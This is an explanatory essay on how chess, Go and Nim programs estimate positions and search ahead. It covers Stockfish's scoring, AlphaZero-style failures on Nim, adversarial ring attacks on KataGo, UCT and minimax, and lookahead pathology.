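The loss rate comes from the same formula with −x in place of x, and the remaining games are draws. The number w determines how quickly the rates change with the score, and it varies with the material left on the board. If w is 0.25, for example, a score of 0 means 96 percent of games are draws. A score of +0.5 means 12 percent wins and 88 percent draws, and a score of +2 means 98 percent wins. Since late 2022 the developers have scaled the displayed score so that +1 always means a win in half the games. The pawn in "one pawn ahead" is therefore now a unit of winning chances, and an extra pawn on the board may be worth more or less than +1.

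These rates hold only for Stockfish playing itself at a particular speed, and the conversion can't correct a bad estimate. Two positions with the same Stockfish score and the same material get the same rates, even if one is a win and the other a loss.

### Why the errors are systematic

Chess has far more positions than any program could store, so every method has to use information about some positions to estimate others. Shannon's formula gives the same score to positions with the same counts. Playouts give similar estimates to positions with a similar mix of continuations. A network's weights determine which positions get similar estimates, and since training sets the weights, nobody chooses those positions in advance.

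The same error therefore recurs across many positions. A formula that doesn't account for a king trapped behind its own pawns gives the wrong value for thousands of positions. We can't expect these errors to cancel out the way independent random errors tend to, and an opponent who discovers one can aim for such positions in game after game.

Nguyen and Ramanujan tested how well Stockfish's estimates separate won positions from lost ones. They collected two sets of about 100,000 positions, all taken after each side had made five moves. Both sides had moved at random in the first set, and had chosen at random among Stockfish's three highest-rated moves in the second. The researchers recorded Stockfish's estimate of each position with no look-ahead, then plotted the won and lost positions separately. Perfect estimates would be higher for every won position than for any lost one, but the two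 groups overlapped, particularly in the second set, where the earlier play had been stronger.

Nobody knows the true values of these positions, so Nguyen and Ramanujan used scores from a search 20 single moves deep instead. They admit that this is "not ideal" but point out that people routinely use strong programs to judge positions. Using these scores could make the estimates look better than they are, because the search relies on the same evaluation function and may repeat some of its errors. It could also make them look worse, because the test counts every position as won or lost according to the sign of the deep score. Many positions that arise from strong play are probably draws, which no estimate could sort correctly. The overlap is good evidence that the estimates are imperfect, but it doesn't show how often they are wrong.

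### Nim, where the true value is known

In Nim we can check estimates against the truth. Take heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9 matches and write each number in binary:

| Heap | Eights | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Number of ones | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

Three of the counts are odd, so the player to move can win by making them all even. To do this, the player must change one heap's digits in the eights, twos and ones columns and leave its fours digit alone. Changing those digits in the heap of 9 turns 1001 into 0010, which is 2, so the player takes seven matches. Any other heap would have to grow, so this is the only winning move.

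Zhou and Riis trained a program of the AlphaZero kind on Nim, in a study that the journal *Machine Learning* published in 2026. The starting heaps were 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, with an extra heap of 11 and then one of 13 in the larger versions. They compared the network's values with the parity rule and counted how often it correctly identified who was winning:

| Heaps | Possible positions | Correct values |
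|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | about 90% |
| 6 | 46,080 | over 60% |
| 7 | 645,120 | about 50% |

With seven heaps, the network did no better than chance. It also chose moves almost at random, and after about 420 rounds of training the program stopped improving against its earlier versions.

Even with five heaps, the program had not learned the rule. At the start of the game, where it had trained most, it gave a probability of 97.9 percent to the winning move, which takes the whole heap of 9. But in the position we worked out above, it gave 97.4 percent to taking eight matches, which loses. A search of more than four million steps did not correct this. The shares that Zhou and Riis report imply that the winning move received one of the first 65,536 steps and about nine of the four million.

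One argument is that parity is hard to learn because part of a position gives no information about the whole. If we cover part of a chessboard, we can still estimate who is ahead from the visible pieces, but if we cover one heap in Nim, the other heaps give no indication of who is winning. A network that learns by finding and strengthening small correlations therefore has none to start from. The labels from early games are also often wrong, because both sides play badly.

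Two further experiments support this explanation. In one, Zhou and Riis replaced the network for five heaps with a table that had a separate entry for each position. The agent chose the best move about twice as often with the table as with the network, although the table's values were no more accurate. In the other, they changed the rules so that each player owned certain heaps and could take matches only from those. The best strategy is then to take one match at a time, and the original network learned this within ten rounds.

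The study used one type of network and modest computing power, and Zhou and Riis say that they did not set out to prove the task impossible. They also wrongly list taking seven from the heap of 9 as one of three winning first moves in the seven-heap game. By the parity rule, that move loses and taking three from that heap wins. The program found neither of the other two moves they list.

Riis has since had more success with a network that also receives the previous position, according to Queen Mary University of London's *NIM*. If the opponent has just disturbed a balanced position, the change in a single heap shows which columns are now unbalanced, so the network can learn a simpler rule. The previous position does not affect the current position's true value, but it makes the right move easier to find.

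### Rings of stones in Go

Nim is an unusual game, so a program that can beat every human at Go might not have large gaps of this kind. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for such gaps in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained a second program to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, using about 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

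In Go, a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. An attacking program got the Go program KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent. The estimate often dropped sharply only one move before the capture.

The attacker won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, enough to play better than any human. When KataGo searched ten million positions per move, the attacker still won 72 percent of 50 games. Yet the attacker was a poor Go player and lost to human amateurs. An expert player on the team learned the trick from the attacker's games and, without a computer's help, won more than 90 percent of his games against a highly ranked KataGo program online. He even won after giving the program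 a head start of nine stones.

The error went beyond a single position, and other very strong programs shared it. Without further training, the attacker also won 6.1 percent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo. Those shares are small but remarkable for a player that beginners can beat.

In December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, began starting a small fraction of its practice games from positions with such rings to fix the problem. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against the new version, even when KataGo searched only 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47 percent of 400 games against the same version searching 4,096 positions per move. The retrained attacker still used rings, but in a slightly different way.

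In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this repair after another year of training, along with two other repairs. A new attacker won 56 percent of games against the May 2024 version of KataGo, even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. They also found a different weakness in the December 2023 version, which would needlessly give away two stones, and the rules would then forbid the recapture it needed. An attacker exploiting this weakness won 91 percent of games, but only when KataGo searched much less.

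For the second repair, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which an attacker learned to beat KataGo and KataGo learned to resist it. The final version of KataGo beat all the earlier attackers. But a new attacker, trained with less than 5 percent as much computing power as the defender, won 81 percent of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move. It won only 4 percent when KataGo searched 4,096, so the repair made attacks harder. The last attacker from the nine rounds, which had trained for longer, still won 42 percent when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move.

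The third repair changed the type of network. KataGo's network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, and Wu had suggested that it judged the safety of a group by a local method that failed on large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a program with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The program reached the level of top human players but lost 78 percent of games to an attacker that used rings.

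By mid-2024, each repair had worked against known attacks or made new ones harder to produce, but none had removed the weakness. Tseng and colleagues think that a much larger collection of attacks might remove it. They suspect that self-play causes the weakness, because a program that practises only against itself faces an opponent with the same blind spot. Neither side tries to capture the ring, so the game never produces the result that would correct the estimate.

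## How does looking ahead turn estimates into a move?

Shannon's formula put White more than five pawns behind in a position where White had checkmate in one move. A program that tries each of White's 20 legal moves before applying the formula finds the checkmate and plays it. This is the simplest form of *lookahead*, in which the agent examines some later positions, estimates the value of the last ones it reaches and works back from those estimates to choose a move.

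Mirrokni, Thain and Vetta (2018), in *On the Implications of Lookahead Search in Game Playing*, point out that two familiar methods are extreme cases of lookahead. An agent that looks one move ahead relies entirely on its estimates. An agent that looks all the way to the end of the game needs no estimates and is simply doing backward induction. Bounded agents work somewhere in between. For a fixed depth d, counted in single moves by either side, the procedure is:

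1. List every legal move, every reply to it, and so on until the lines are d single moves long.
2. Give each last position an estimate, or its actual result if the game is over.
3. Work back by minimax as if the estimates were true values.
4. Play the move with the highest value. After the opponent replies, start again from the new position.

If e(p) is the estimate of position p for the side to move, then

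V(p, 0) = e(p)

V(p, d) = the largest −V(q, d − 1), over all positions q that one legal move reaches from p.

The second line is the definition of the true value with a depth added. All the guesswork is in the first line.

Suppose the two sides have equal material, and White can bring out a knight or use the queen to take a pawn that another pawn protects. To keep the example small, Black has only two replies to each move. The estimates are in pawns, from White's point of view.

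| White's move | Estimate after it | Black's reply | Estimate after the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| queen takes pawn | +1 | pawn takes queen | −8 |
| queen takes pawn | +1 | king steps aside | +1 |
| knight comes out | +0.2 | knight comes out | 0 |
| knight comes out | +0.2 | pawn advances | +0.1 |

An agent playing White that looks only one move ahead takes the pawn, because it estimates the capture at +1 and the knight move at +0.2. If it also considers Black's reply, it brings out the knight instead. Black would answer the capture by taking the queen, which makes the capture worth −8, while Black's best reply to the knight move leaves the game level.

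In chess, searching one move further, by either player, multiplies the work by about 30. A search to depth six reaches about 729 million final positions, and one to depth eight reaches about 656 billion. Carlini (2026), in *Could a modern chess engine on a Pentium have defeated Kasparov*, puts the speed of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in a 1997 match, at over 200 million positions per second. At that speed, a full search to depth six takes about four seconds, and one to depth eight takes nearly an hour.

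Programs avoid most of this work by skipping replies that can't affect the choice of move. Suppose the program examines the knight move first and finds that it is worth 0. It then examines the queen's capture and finds a reply that leaves White at −8. It can skip Black's other replies, because Black would choose one of them only if it were even worse for White. This shortcut, called *alpha-beta pruning*, doesn't change the value of the best move. As with the proofs for checkers and Othello, always trying the best move first would cut the work to about its square root, so in the four seconds it takes to look six single moves ahead, the program could look about twelve ahead. A program can't order moves perfectly without already knowing which are best, but even a rough order saves a great deal of work.

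### Losses just beyond the search depth

A program that looked only one move ahead would lose its queen in the example, because it stops halfway through an exchange. Looking two moves ahead avoids this mistake, but at any fixed depth some lines will still end halfway through an exchange.

A formula like Shannon's needs quiet positions, so programs search beyond the last position, considering only captures. The side to move either accepts the estimate or makes a capture that improves its result, and then the other side has the same choice. This extra search has to end because the players run out of pieces to take. After White's queen takes the pawn, Black can stop there, a pawn down, or take the queen. Even a program that looks one move ahead now gives White's capture its proper value of −8.

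Lookahead can also lead a program to make a loss worse by postponing it, which is called the *horizon effect*. Suppose a program playing White looks two single moves ahead, and Black is about to take White's bishop, which has no escape. If White makes a useful quiet move, Black takes the bishop and White is at −3. White can instead give check with a pawn, which forces Black to take the pawn with the king. That line ends at −1, so the program chooses it. The bishop is still lost, but its capture now lies beyond the second move. On the next turn the choice is between −4 and −2, so the program gives up a second pawn. Then the checks run out and Black takes the bishop, so White has lost five pawns' worth of material instead of three.

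Searching through captures does not help here. After the king takes the pawn, it is White's turn, and White can accept the estimate of −1 because the threat is Black's. Many programs therefore don't count a check and the reply to it toward the depth, at least up to some limit. The search then continues for two single moves after the pawn is taken and finds that Black takes the bishop anyway. The check is now worth −4 and the quiet move −3, so White plays the quiet move and keeps the pawns.

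This still leaves delays that involve neither checks nor captures. If White can attack Black's rook with a pawn, Black has to use a move to save it, and the loss of the bishop may again fall just outside the search.

### Searching the promising moves more

*Monte Carlo tree search* has no fixed depth. It adds one position to its tree at a time and goes deeper where the results so far look good. It first became prominent in Go programs. Each round has three steps:

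1. *Selection.* Starting from the current position, the program follows moves down the tree, choosing each by a fixed rule, until it reaches a position it has not examined.
2. *Evaluation.* It estimates the new position with random playouts, a formula or a neural network. If the game is over there, it uses the result.
3. *Update.* It adds the position to the tree and includes the new number in the average of every position it passed through on the way.

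The most common selection rule is *UCT*, short for "upper confidence bounds applied to trees". Its designers took it from the problem of a gambler who faces several slot machines with unknown payouts and has to divide his coins between trying them out and playing the one that has paid best. At each position, the program picks the move with the highest score:

score = average result + c × √(ln N / n)

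N is the number of visits to the current position, n is the number of visits to the move, and ln is the natural logarithm. The first term favours moves that have done well, and the second favours moves the program has rarely tried. The constant c sets the balance between them.

For example, when c = 1 and a position has had 20 visits, a move A with 12 visits and an average of 0.60 scores 0.60 + √(3.00/12) = 1.10. A move B with 8 visits and an average of 0.50 scores 0.50 + √(3.00/8) = 1.11. The program examines B next, although A has the better average.

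If the new position under B gets an estimate of 0.2, B's average falls to 0.47 and its visits rise to 9. B now scores 1.05 and A still scores 1.10, so the program goes back to A. If the estimate had been 1, B would have scored 1.14 and the program would have stayed with B. When time runs out, the program plays the move with the highest average.

An average over many continuations can come close to the minimax value because the program also applies the rule to the opponent's moves, with the averages counted from the opponent's side, so most visits go to the opponent's best replies. Random playouts gave 0.8 to the losing move that Black could punish with only one of ten replies. UCT with c = 1 tries each reply once and then keeps returning to the one that wins for Black. After 99 visits, 90 of them to the winning reply, the average is (9 − 90)/99, or about −0.82, close to the true value of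 −1.

AlphaZero uses the same three steps but changes the second term of the score to include P, the probability that its network gives the move before the search:

score = average result + c × P × √N / (1 + n).

In our example, suppose the network gives A a probability of 0.6 and B only 0.05. With c = 1, A scores 0.60 + 0.21 = 0.81 and B scores 0.50 + 0.02 = 0.52. The program now stays with A, so it wastes less time on moves that seem bad based on its training. But if the network wrongly gives the best move a tiny probability, the program may hardly explore it. This helps explain the Nim result in which the winning move received about nine of four million steps.

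### How long UCT can take

With enough time, UCT finds the best move. Nguyen and Ramanujan credit this result to Kocsis and Szepesvári, who introduced the rule in 2006. The guarantee comes from the logarithm. While the program does not try a move, n stays the same and N keeps rising, so the move's score grows without limit and the program eventually tries it again. Because the logarithm grows slowly, the program spends a shrinking share of its visits on inferior moves.

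In 2007, Coquelin and Munos showed that in the worst case the time UCT needs to find the best move grows faster than exponentially with the depth of the tree. A rough calculation shows how this can happen. With c = 1, a move whose average is 1 below the best alternative gets about ln N of the first N visits to a position. Suppose the best line begins with several moves that all look this bad until the search reaches the end of the line. For the last of these moves to get three visits, the position before it needs about e³, or 20. For that position to get 20 visits, the one before it needs about e²⁰, or nearly 500 million. The position one step further back needs a number of visits with more than 200 million digits. In 2020, Shah, Xie and Xu proposed a corrected version of UCT that converges faster.

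UCT can also fail within a few moves in ordinary chess. Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman argued in 2010 that it tends to misjudge *shallow traps*, positions that the opponent can win by a short forced line. Suppose White has a tempting move, but Black can reply by sacrificing the queen and give checkmate on the next move. Most continuations after the sacrifice are terrible for Black, so the sacrifice has a low average after a few visits and the program turns to Black's other replies. White's move keeps looking good until the program finds the checkmate. A minimax search to depth four covers every line of that length, so it finds the checkmate.

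Despite this weakness, both kinds of search produce programs far stronger than any human. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) cites an April 2026 list of chess programs that gives Stockfish, which uses alpha-beta search, an Elo rating of 3652, and Leela Chess Zero, which uses Monte Carlo tree search, a rating of 3444. Elo ratings measure playing strength by results, so a player rated 200 points higher than an opponent should score about 75% of the points, and one rated 400 points higher about 90%. Traps may account for part of Stockfish's lead, but the two programs also estimate positions differently, so the ratings don't show which search method is better.

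### Trading computation for better methods

Deep Blue depended on speed, with 480 chips built specially for chess. A modern program might have needed much less computing power. *Measuring hardware overhang* describes a 2020 experiment that gave Stockfish 8, an older version of the program, less and less computation. In a follow-up, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, the same writer reported that Stockfish 8 had a rating of about 3,400 under tournament conditions and about 3,000 with the computing power of a 1997 home computer. The writer estimated that it would have matched Kasparov on a processor on sale in 1994.

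In November 2026, Carlini reported a test on a real machine of that era. He bought a used computer with a 200 MHz Pentium Pro, a processor released in November 1995, and 64 megabytes of memory. He ran two programs on it. One was Crafty, a strong program from 1996, first in its original form and then with modern methods added. The other was the current Stockfish, adapted to the old processor. He measured these ratings at different thinking times per move:

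| Program | Computer | 1 second | 10 seconds | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crafty, 1996 version | Pentium Pro | 1999 ± 90 | 2383 ± 77 | |
| Crafty, 1996 version | modern | 2614 ± 97 | | |
| Crafty with modern methods | Pentium Pro | 2718 ± 34 | 2974 ± 74 | |
| Stockfish, basic adaptation | Pentium Pro | 2496 ± 64 | 2940 ± 76 | |
| Stockfish, tuned to the processor | Pentium Pro | 2846 ± 35 | 3109 ± 79 | 3180 ± 80 |

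More thinking time made every program stronger, but the gains seem to shrink. For the tuned Stockfish, going from one second to ten added 263 points, or about 125 for each tripling of the time. Tripling it again, from ten seconds to thirty, added 71.

At one second per move, a modern computer added 615 points to the old Crafty, and modern methods on the old computer added 719. Carlini concludes that better programming accounts for most of the progress since 1996. For Crafty, the difference between the two gains is about as large as the margins of error, so it is safer to call them similar. His 100-game match supports his conclusion more strongly. The modern program on the Pentium Pro won 78 games, drew 17 and lost 5 against the 1996 Crafty on modern hardware.

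Carlini concludes that the old machine would have beaten Kasparov, and he is probably right. He estimates its rating at 3300 in a classical game, where it would have about six minutes per move, compared with just under 2800 for Kasparov. He extrapolated the 3300 figure from shorter times because a single machine could not play enough games that slowly. The estimate is loose, since the last step of the trend is 71 points between two ratings that are each uncertain by about 80. But the rating of 3180 at 30 seconds was measured, and it is already almost 400 points above Kasparov's. Ratings from games between programs may not exactly match those from human tournaments, but an error of 400 points would be very large.

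The modern methods Carlini added to Crafty included a neural network for estimating positions, a better search through captures, and a rule for searching less deeply after moves that seem unlikely to be best. The 719 points therefore come from both better estimates and better choices about what to search, and his headline figures don't separate the two.

### Chess without search

*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) describes a chess program that relies on estimates alone, with no search. Researchers at Google DeepMind collected positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish 16 estimate the chance of winning after each legal move. The largest training set contained 15.3 billion of these estimates. The researchers trained neural networks with up to 270 million adjustable weights to predict them from the position alone. To play, the program rates every legal move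 and picks the one with the highest rating, without examining any replies.

The network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games on the website Lichess, about the level of a grandmaster. Stockfish's rating of 3652 comes from a different group of opponents and a different speed of play, so we can't subtract one rating from the other to measure how much search adds to playing strength. The network also played well in positions that were not in its training data, so it had not simply memorised its training positions.

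This result still depended on search, because Stockfish had used it to produce the values that the network learned. The researchers ran the searches once, before training, and the network reuses what it learned in every later game. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes this as distilling a search-based method into a network. The experiment shows that a network can store much of what a search finds, but not that anyone could have obtained such good estimates without searching.

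A good estimate can also reflect things that search has trouble finding. In a *fortress*, the weaker side sets up a defence that the stronger side can never break. Suppose White is a rook up and can keep the rook, but can't make progress with it. A program that counts pieces may look 20 single moves ahead and find that White is still a rook up in every final position. To prove the draw by search alone, the program might have to look ahead until the fifty-move rule ends the game. "Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model" gives an example in which a network with 240 million weights found the only move that reaches a fortress and correctly evaluated the position as a draw.

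## Can looking further ahead make the choice worse?

Every program in Carlini's test played better when it had longer to think, but looking further ahead doesn't help in every game. In 1980, the computer scientist Dana Nau proved in *Pathology on Game Trees* that there are infinitely many games in which searching deeper makes the choice of move worse, unless the search reaches the end of the game. Researchers call this effect *lookahead pathology*. Before Nau's proof, almost everyone who worked on game-playing programs expected deeper search to improve play in any game. D. F. Beal found the effect independently in the early 1980s, according to *Avoiding game-tree pathology in 2-player adversarial search* (Zuckerman, Wilson and Nau, 2018).

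### Nau's theorem

Nau's games have no draws, so in every position one side can force a win. Each position offers m + n moves. If the player to move can force a win, m of the moves keep it and the other n lose it. If the player to move cannot, every move loses. Nau called the game tree with these rules G(m,n). A player in a winning position who picks a move at random keeps the win with probability m/(m + n).

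The agent chooses by a minimax search to depth d and breaks ties at random. Nau assumed that the errors in its estimates are independent, so misjudging one position does not make the agent more likely to misjudge the next. He also assumed that errors of a given size are equally common in won and lost positions.

He proved that as d grows, the probability of a correct choice tends to m/(m + n), the same as for a random move. The theorem holds for all but finitely many pairs m and n, and for "almost every" pattern of errors, meaning that a random pattern has probability 0 of being an exception.

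We can follow the decline in G(1,1), where every position offers two moves. Suppose White is winning, so one move is good and the other is bad. The evaluation function returns only "win" or "loss" and is wrong 10 percent of the time. Let g be the probability that the good move looks like a win for White after the search, and b the probability that the bad move does. White chooses correctly if only the good move looks won, and half the time if the two look the same:

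P(correct) = g(1 − b) + ½[gb + (1 − g)(1 − b)] = ½(1 + g − b)

At depth 1, White estimates the two positions directly, so g = 0.9 and b = 0.1. White chooses correctly with probability ½(1 + 0.8) = 0.90.

At depth 2, White estimates the positions after Black's replies, and a move looks won only if both replies to it look won for White. After the good move, both replies leave White winning, so g = 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. After the bad move, one reply keeps Black's win and the other loses it, so b = 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The probability of choosing the good move falls to ½(1 + 0.72) = 0.86.

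The same steps give about 0.83 at depth 3, 0.77 at depth 4 and 0.53 at depth 10, where White does little better than by tossing a coin.

### Treating guesses as facts

Minimax is the right rule for true values, but lookahead applies it to estimates. In *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax* (written in the 1980s, put online in 2013), Abramson calls this kind of substitution of estimates for true values "a cardinal sin of statistics". The highest of several noisy estimates is often too high, and minimax passes it up the tree as though it were exact.

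Wilson, Parker and Nau (2009), in *Error Minimizing Minimax*, worked out how one step of search changes the error when each position offers two moves. With an evaluation function that is wrong 10 percent of the time, the results are:

| True position for the player to move | How the search gets it wrong | Error after one step |
|---|---|---|
| both moves win | both look lost | 1% |
| one move wins, one loses | the winning move looks lost and the losing move looks lost | 9% |
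| both moves lose | at least one looks won | 19% |

Only lost positions become harder to judge, but G(1,1) has many of them, and the rise in their error rate from 10 to 19 percent outweighs the fall from 10 to 9 percent for won positions. The error rate for lost positions grows with the number of moves. If all ten moves in a position lose, the chance that at least one looks won is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 percent. As these errors build up over several levels, the moves at the top of the tree increasingly get the same value, and the agent has to choose among them at random. Nau identified these ties as the reason for his theorem.

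Zuckerman and colleagues argue that every interesting game must contain positions where all moves lose, because otherwise one player could never win. Their conclusion that every such game has places where searching further does harm goes a little too far, because a lost position can become easier to judge if the search continues past it. Wilson and colleagues note that if a lost position has two moves, and each leads to a position where the opponent has two winning replies, the error after two steps is only about 2 percent, well below the original 10 percent.

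### The same board with related squares

One might object that real evaluation functions become more accurate towards the end of a game, so a deeper search should have better estimates to work with. *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games* (Nau, 1982) tested this on a game that the computer scientist Judea Pearl had invented for another purpose. It starts with a board of squares, each marked 1 or 0 at random. One player cuts the board in half vertically and discards a half, then the other cuts what remains in half horizontally and discards a half, and they take turns until one square is left. If that square is a 1, whoever moved last wins, and otherwise the opponent wins. The obvious way to estimate a position's value is to count the 1s left on the board, and this estimate becomes much more accurate as the board shrinks.

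Nau then changed only how he filled the board. He assigned +1 or −1 at random to every move in the game tree and marked a square 1 if the numbers on the path to it added up to more than zero. Squares that players reach by mostly the same moves now tend to have the same mark. With 14 moves left and one good move out of two, the probability of choosing correctly was:

| Search depth | Independent squares | Related squares |
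|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.1% | 87.7% |
| 4 | 58.0% | 92.2% |
| 8 | 56.2% | 95.9% |
| 12 | 50.1% | 98.1% |
| 13 | 100% | 100% |

Nau calculated the figures for independent squares exactly and simulated 3,200 games for the others. At depth 13 only one move remains, so counting squares shows for certain who wins. At depth 12 on the independent board, searching did no better than choosing at random.

Both games had the same rules, moves and evaluation function, so the difference in results must come from how neighbouring positions are related. In the version where neighbouring positions were independent, looking further ahead still made the choice worse, even though estimates were better near the end of the game.

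### Why chess mostly escapes

A chess move leaves nearly all the pieces where they were, so a strong position usually leads to other strong positions. A program comparing two moves therefore compares two groups of similar positions, and one misjudged position matters less.

Errors in the estimates for different positions are also related. Zuckerman and colleagues describe a 2005 study by Sadikov, Bratko and Kononenko of the chess ending with king and rook against king, which found that deeper search could make the values less accurate but the choice of move better. The evaluation function was biased by about the same amount in all the positions the search compared, so it still ranked them in the right order. If every estimate is two pawns too high, for example, the best move still gets the highest value. Shared errors, which let an attacker trap KataGo in game after game, can therefore also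 keep deeper search from leading to worse moves.

Mitja Luštrek's *Pathology in heuristic search* gives an explanation that doesn't depend on related positions. In Beal's model, each position is a win or a loss, and the chance of mistaking one for the other is the same at every depth. Luštrek instead gave positions values on a continuous scale and kept the typical size of the error constant. A single move can change the value only by a limited amount. If the current position is roughly level, positions one move away are roughly level too, but some positions ten moves away are clearly won or clearly lost, and an error of the same size rarely makes one look like the other. The chance of mistaking a win for a loss therefore falls with depth, and in his model this was enough to remove the pathology.

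On a continuous scale, taking the higher of two estimates can also correct an error. Suppose one move is truly worth +1 and another +0.5, and the agent estimates them at +0.4 and +0.6. The agent then values the position at +0.6, which is closer to its true value of +1 than the better move's estimate of +0.4. The weaker move does harm only when its estimate exceeds +1, which happens less often.

This protection requires an evaluation function with enough distinct values. Minimax discards high and low values at each level, so if the function has only a few, soon two are left and the pathology returns. Chess programs typically use thousands of values.

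Pearl offered another reason, that some lines of play end early. He calculated that in games like his, the error would have to fall by more than half with each extra level of search to prevent pathology, and hardly any evaluation function improves that fast. But when he scattered finished games at random through the tree, the pathology disappeared, because those positions have exact values. Chess likewise has checkmates at all depths. Abramson tested the idea on Pearl's game by having the evaluation function recognise certain boards as already decided, such as one with a complete row of 1s. The new function did not get worse with depth in any setting where simply counting 1s did. This contrast supports Pearl's explanation, although Abramson played only 100 games per setting and the patterns he chose favoured one player.

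Each of these features removes the pathology from some artificial game, and chess has all of them, so its immunity can't tell us which matters most. Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010), in *When is it better not to look ahead?*, varied several factors together in simulations. Zuckerman and colleagues report that three made pathology more likely and more severe:

- more moves per position
- fewer distinct values in the evaluation function
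- less similarity between nearby positions

Nau and colleagues also found exceptions in familiar games. In two chess endings, whose true values are known, looking further ahead was better overall but worse in 5.5 to 9.2 percent of positions. In Kalah, in which players sow seeds around a ring of pits and try to collect the most, deeper search did worse throughout the game once there were enough moves to choose from. However, they had changed the rules to make the experiment easier. Games lasted a fixed number of moves, and players could "move" from an empty pit but didn't get the usual extra turns. These changes could affect how closely neighbouring positions resemble each other, so the result is weaker evidence about Kalah as people play it.

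### More thinking time for UCT

Nguyen and Ramanujan found that looking further ahead can also make the choice worse with the Monte Carlo method UCT, even though UCT averages results instead of taking the highest and lowest, as minimax does.

In their artificial games, as in Nau's, every position is a win for one side, and a player in a losing position has only losing moves. In a winning position, one randomly chosen move is guaranteed to keep the win, and each of the others loses it with probability γ, which they call the *critical rate*. When γ is 0, a winning player can't make a mistake. When γ is 1, only one move keeps the win, and with two moves per position the game is Nau's G(1,1).

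To measure how unforgiving chess is, they took positions from 10 and 36 single moves into the game, about 20,000 for each combination of depth and style of play. For each position, they calculated the critical rate, which is the share of alternatives to the best move that changed who was ahead according to a deep Stockfish search. The rate was above 0.9 in 40 to 50 percent of positions. Later in the game, most positions had a rate either below 0.1 or above 0.9.

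These figures probably overstate how harsh chess is, because the count, like the test of Stockfish's estimates, treats likely draws as wins or losses. For example, if the best move scores +0.1 and all the others score −0.1, the critical rate is 1, even though every move probably leads to a draw.

Their theorem concerns games with γ = 1. It states that UCT with a budget of N positions will show pathology, even if it knows the true value of every position it examines, whenever the exploration constant c satisfies

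c ≥ √(N³ / (2 ln N))

For N = 10,000, c must be at least about 233,000, compared with 1 in the earlier examples of UCT. With so large a constant, the bonus for rarely tried moves far outweighs the average results, so the program spreads its visits evenly over the tree and averages over good and bad replies alike. As the tree deepens, the share of winning positions after a good move approaches the share after a bad one, as it did for random playouts, and the program can no longer tell the moves apart. The theorem therefore describes a search that makes almost no use of its results, which nobody would choose in practice.

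The experiments are closer to normal use. Nguyen and Ramanujan generated 500 games, each 50 moves long, for every combination of settings, and ran UCT for between 10 and 100,000 rounds of search. The accompanying code, *mcts lp*, lists two, five and eight moves per position. To imitate a real evaluation function, they drew each estimate at random from the scores Stockfish gave to won or lost chess positions.

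With γ = 1, UCT got worse with more search at all five exploration constants tested, often at values far below the theorem's bound. With γ = 0.9, the decline appeared mainly when there were many moves and the exploration constant was large, and with γ = 0.5 it almost vanished. When UCT was given true values instead of noisy estimates, the decline appeared at high levels of exploration. So more search can make UCT worse even at modest exploration constants, but this seems to require noisy estimates and a very unforgiving game.

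These results do not show that chess programs using Monte Carlo search get worse with more time. Nguyen and Ramanujan drew a separate estimate for each position, so the errors were independent, as in Nau's theorem, whereas Stockfish tends to repeat an error across similar positions. In these games, minimax with alpha-beta pruning also got worse with depth once γ reached about 0.7, but in actual chess it improves with depth. The model must therefore leave out something that prevents pathology in chess, and that may prevent it in UCT too. Nguyen and Ramanujan leave open whether the effect occurs in real applications and advise users to plot performance against search time before relying on more search.

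### Combining uncertain estimates

If the trouble comes from treating estimates as exact, an agent could carry its uncertainty up the tree. Pearl proposed using each estimate as the probability that White can force a win, and combining these with the *product rule*. When it is White's turn, White wins unless every move fails, and when it is Black's turn, White wins only if every reply does:

White to move: p = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…

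Black to move: p = p₁ × p₂ × …

Suppose White's move A allows two replies, each leaving White a 0.6 chance of having a forced win. Move B also allows two replies, with chances of 0.55 and 1. Minimax uses only the worst reply, so it values A at 0.6 and B at 0.55 and picks A. The product rule values A at 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and B at 0.55 × 1 = 0.55. It picks B because A gives Black two chances of a refutation.

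Multiplying the chances is correct only if the two uncertainties are independent. If both replies to A depend on whether the same attack works, White's chance after A is 0.6, because multiplying would count the same uncertainty twice.

*Pathology on Game Trees Revisited, and an Alternative to Minimaxing* (Nau, 1983) reports simulations in which the product rule avoided pathology on Pearl's independent board and chose correctly significantly more often than minimax. On the board with related squares, the two methods were almost equally accurate. When they played 3,200 games against each other, the product rule won only marginally more. The product rule also got worse with depth when Wilson and colleagues used an evaluation function that returned only a win or a loss, with a fixed error rate.

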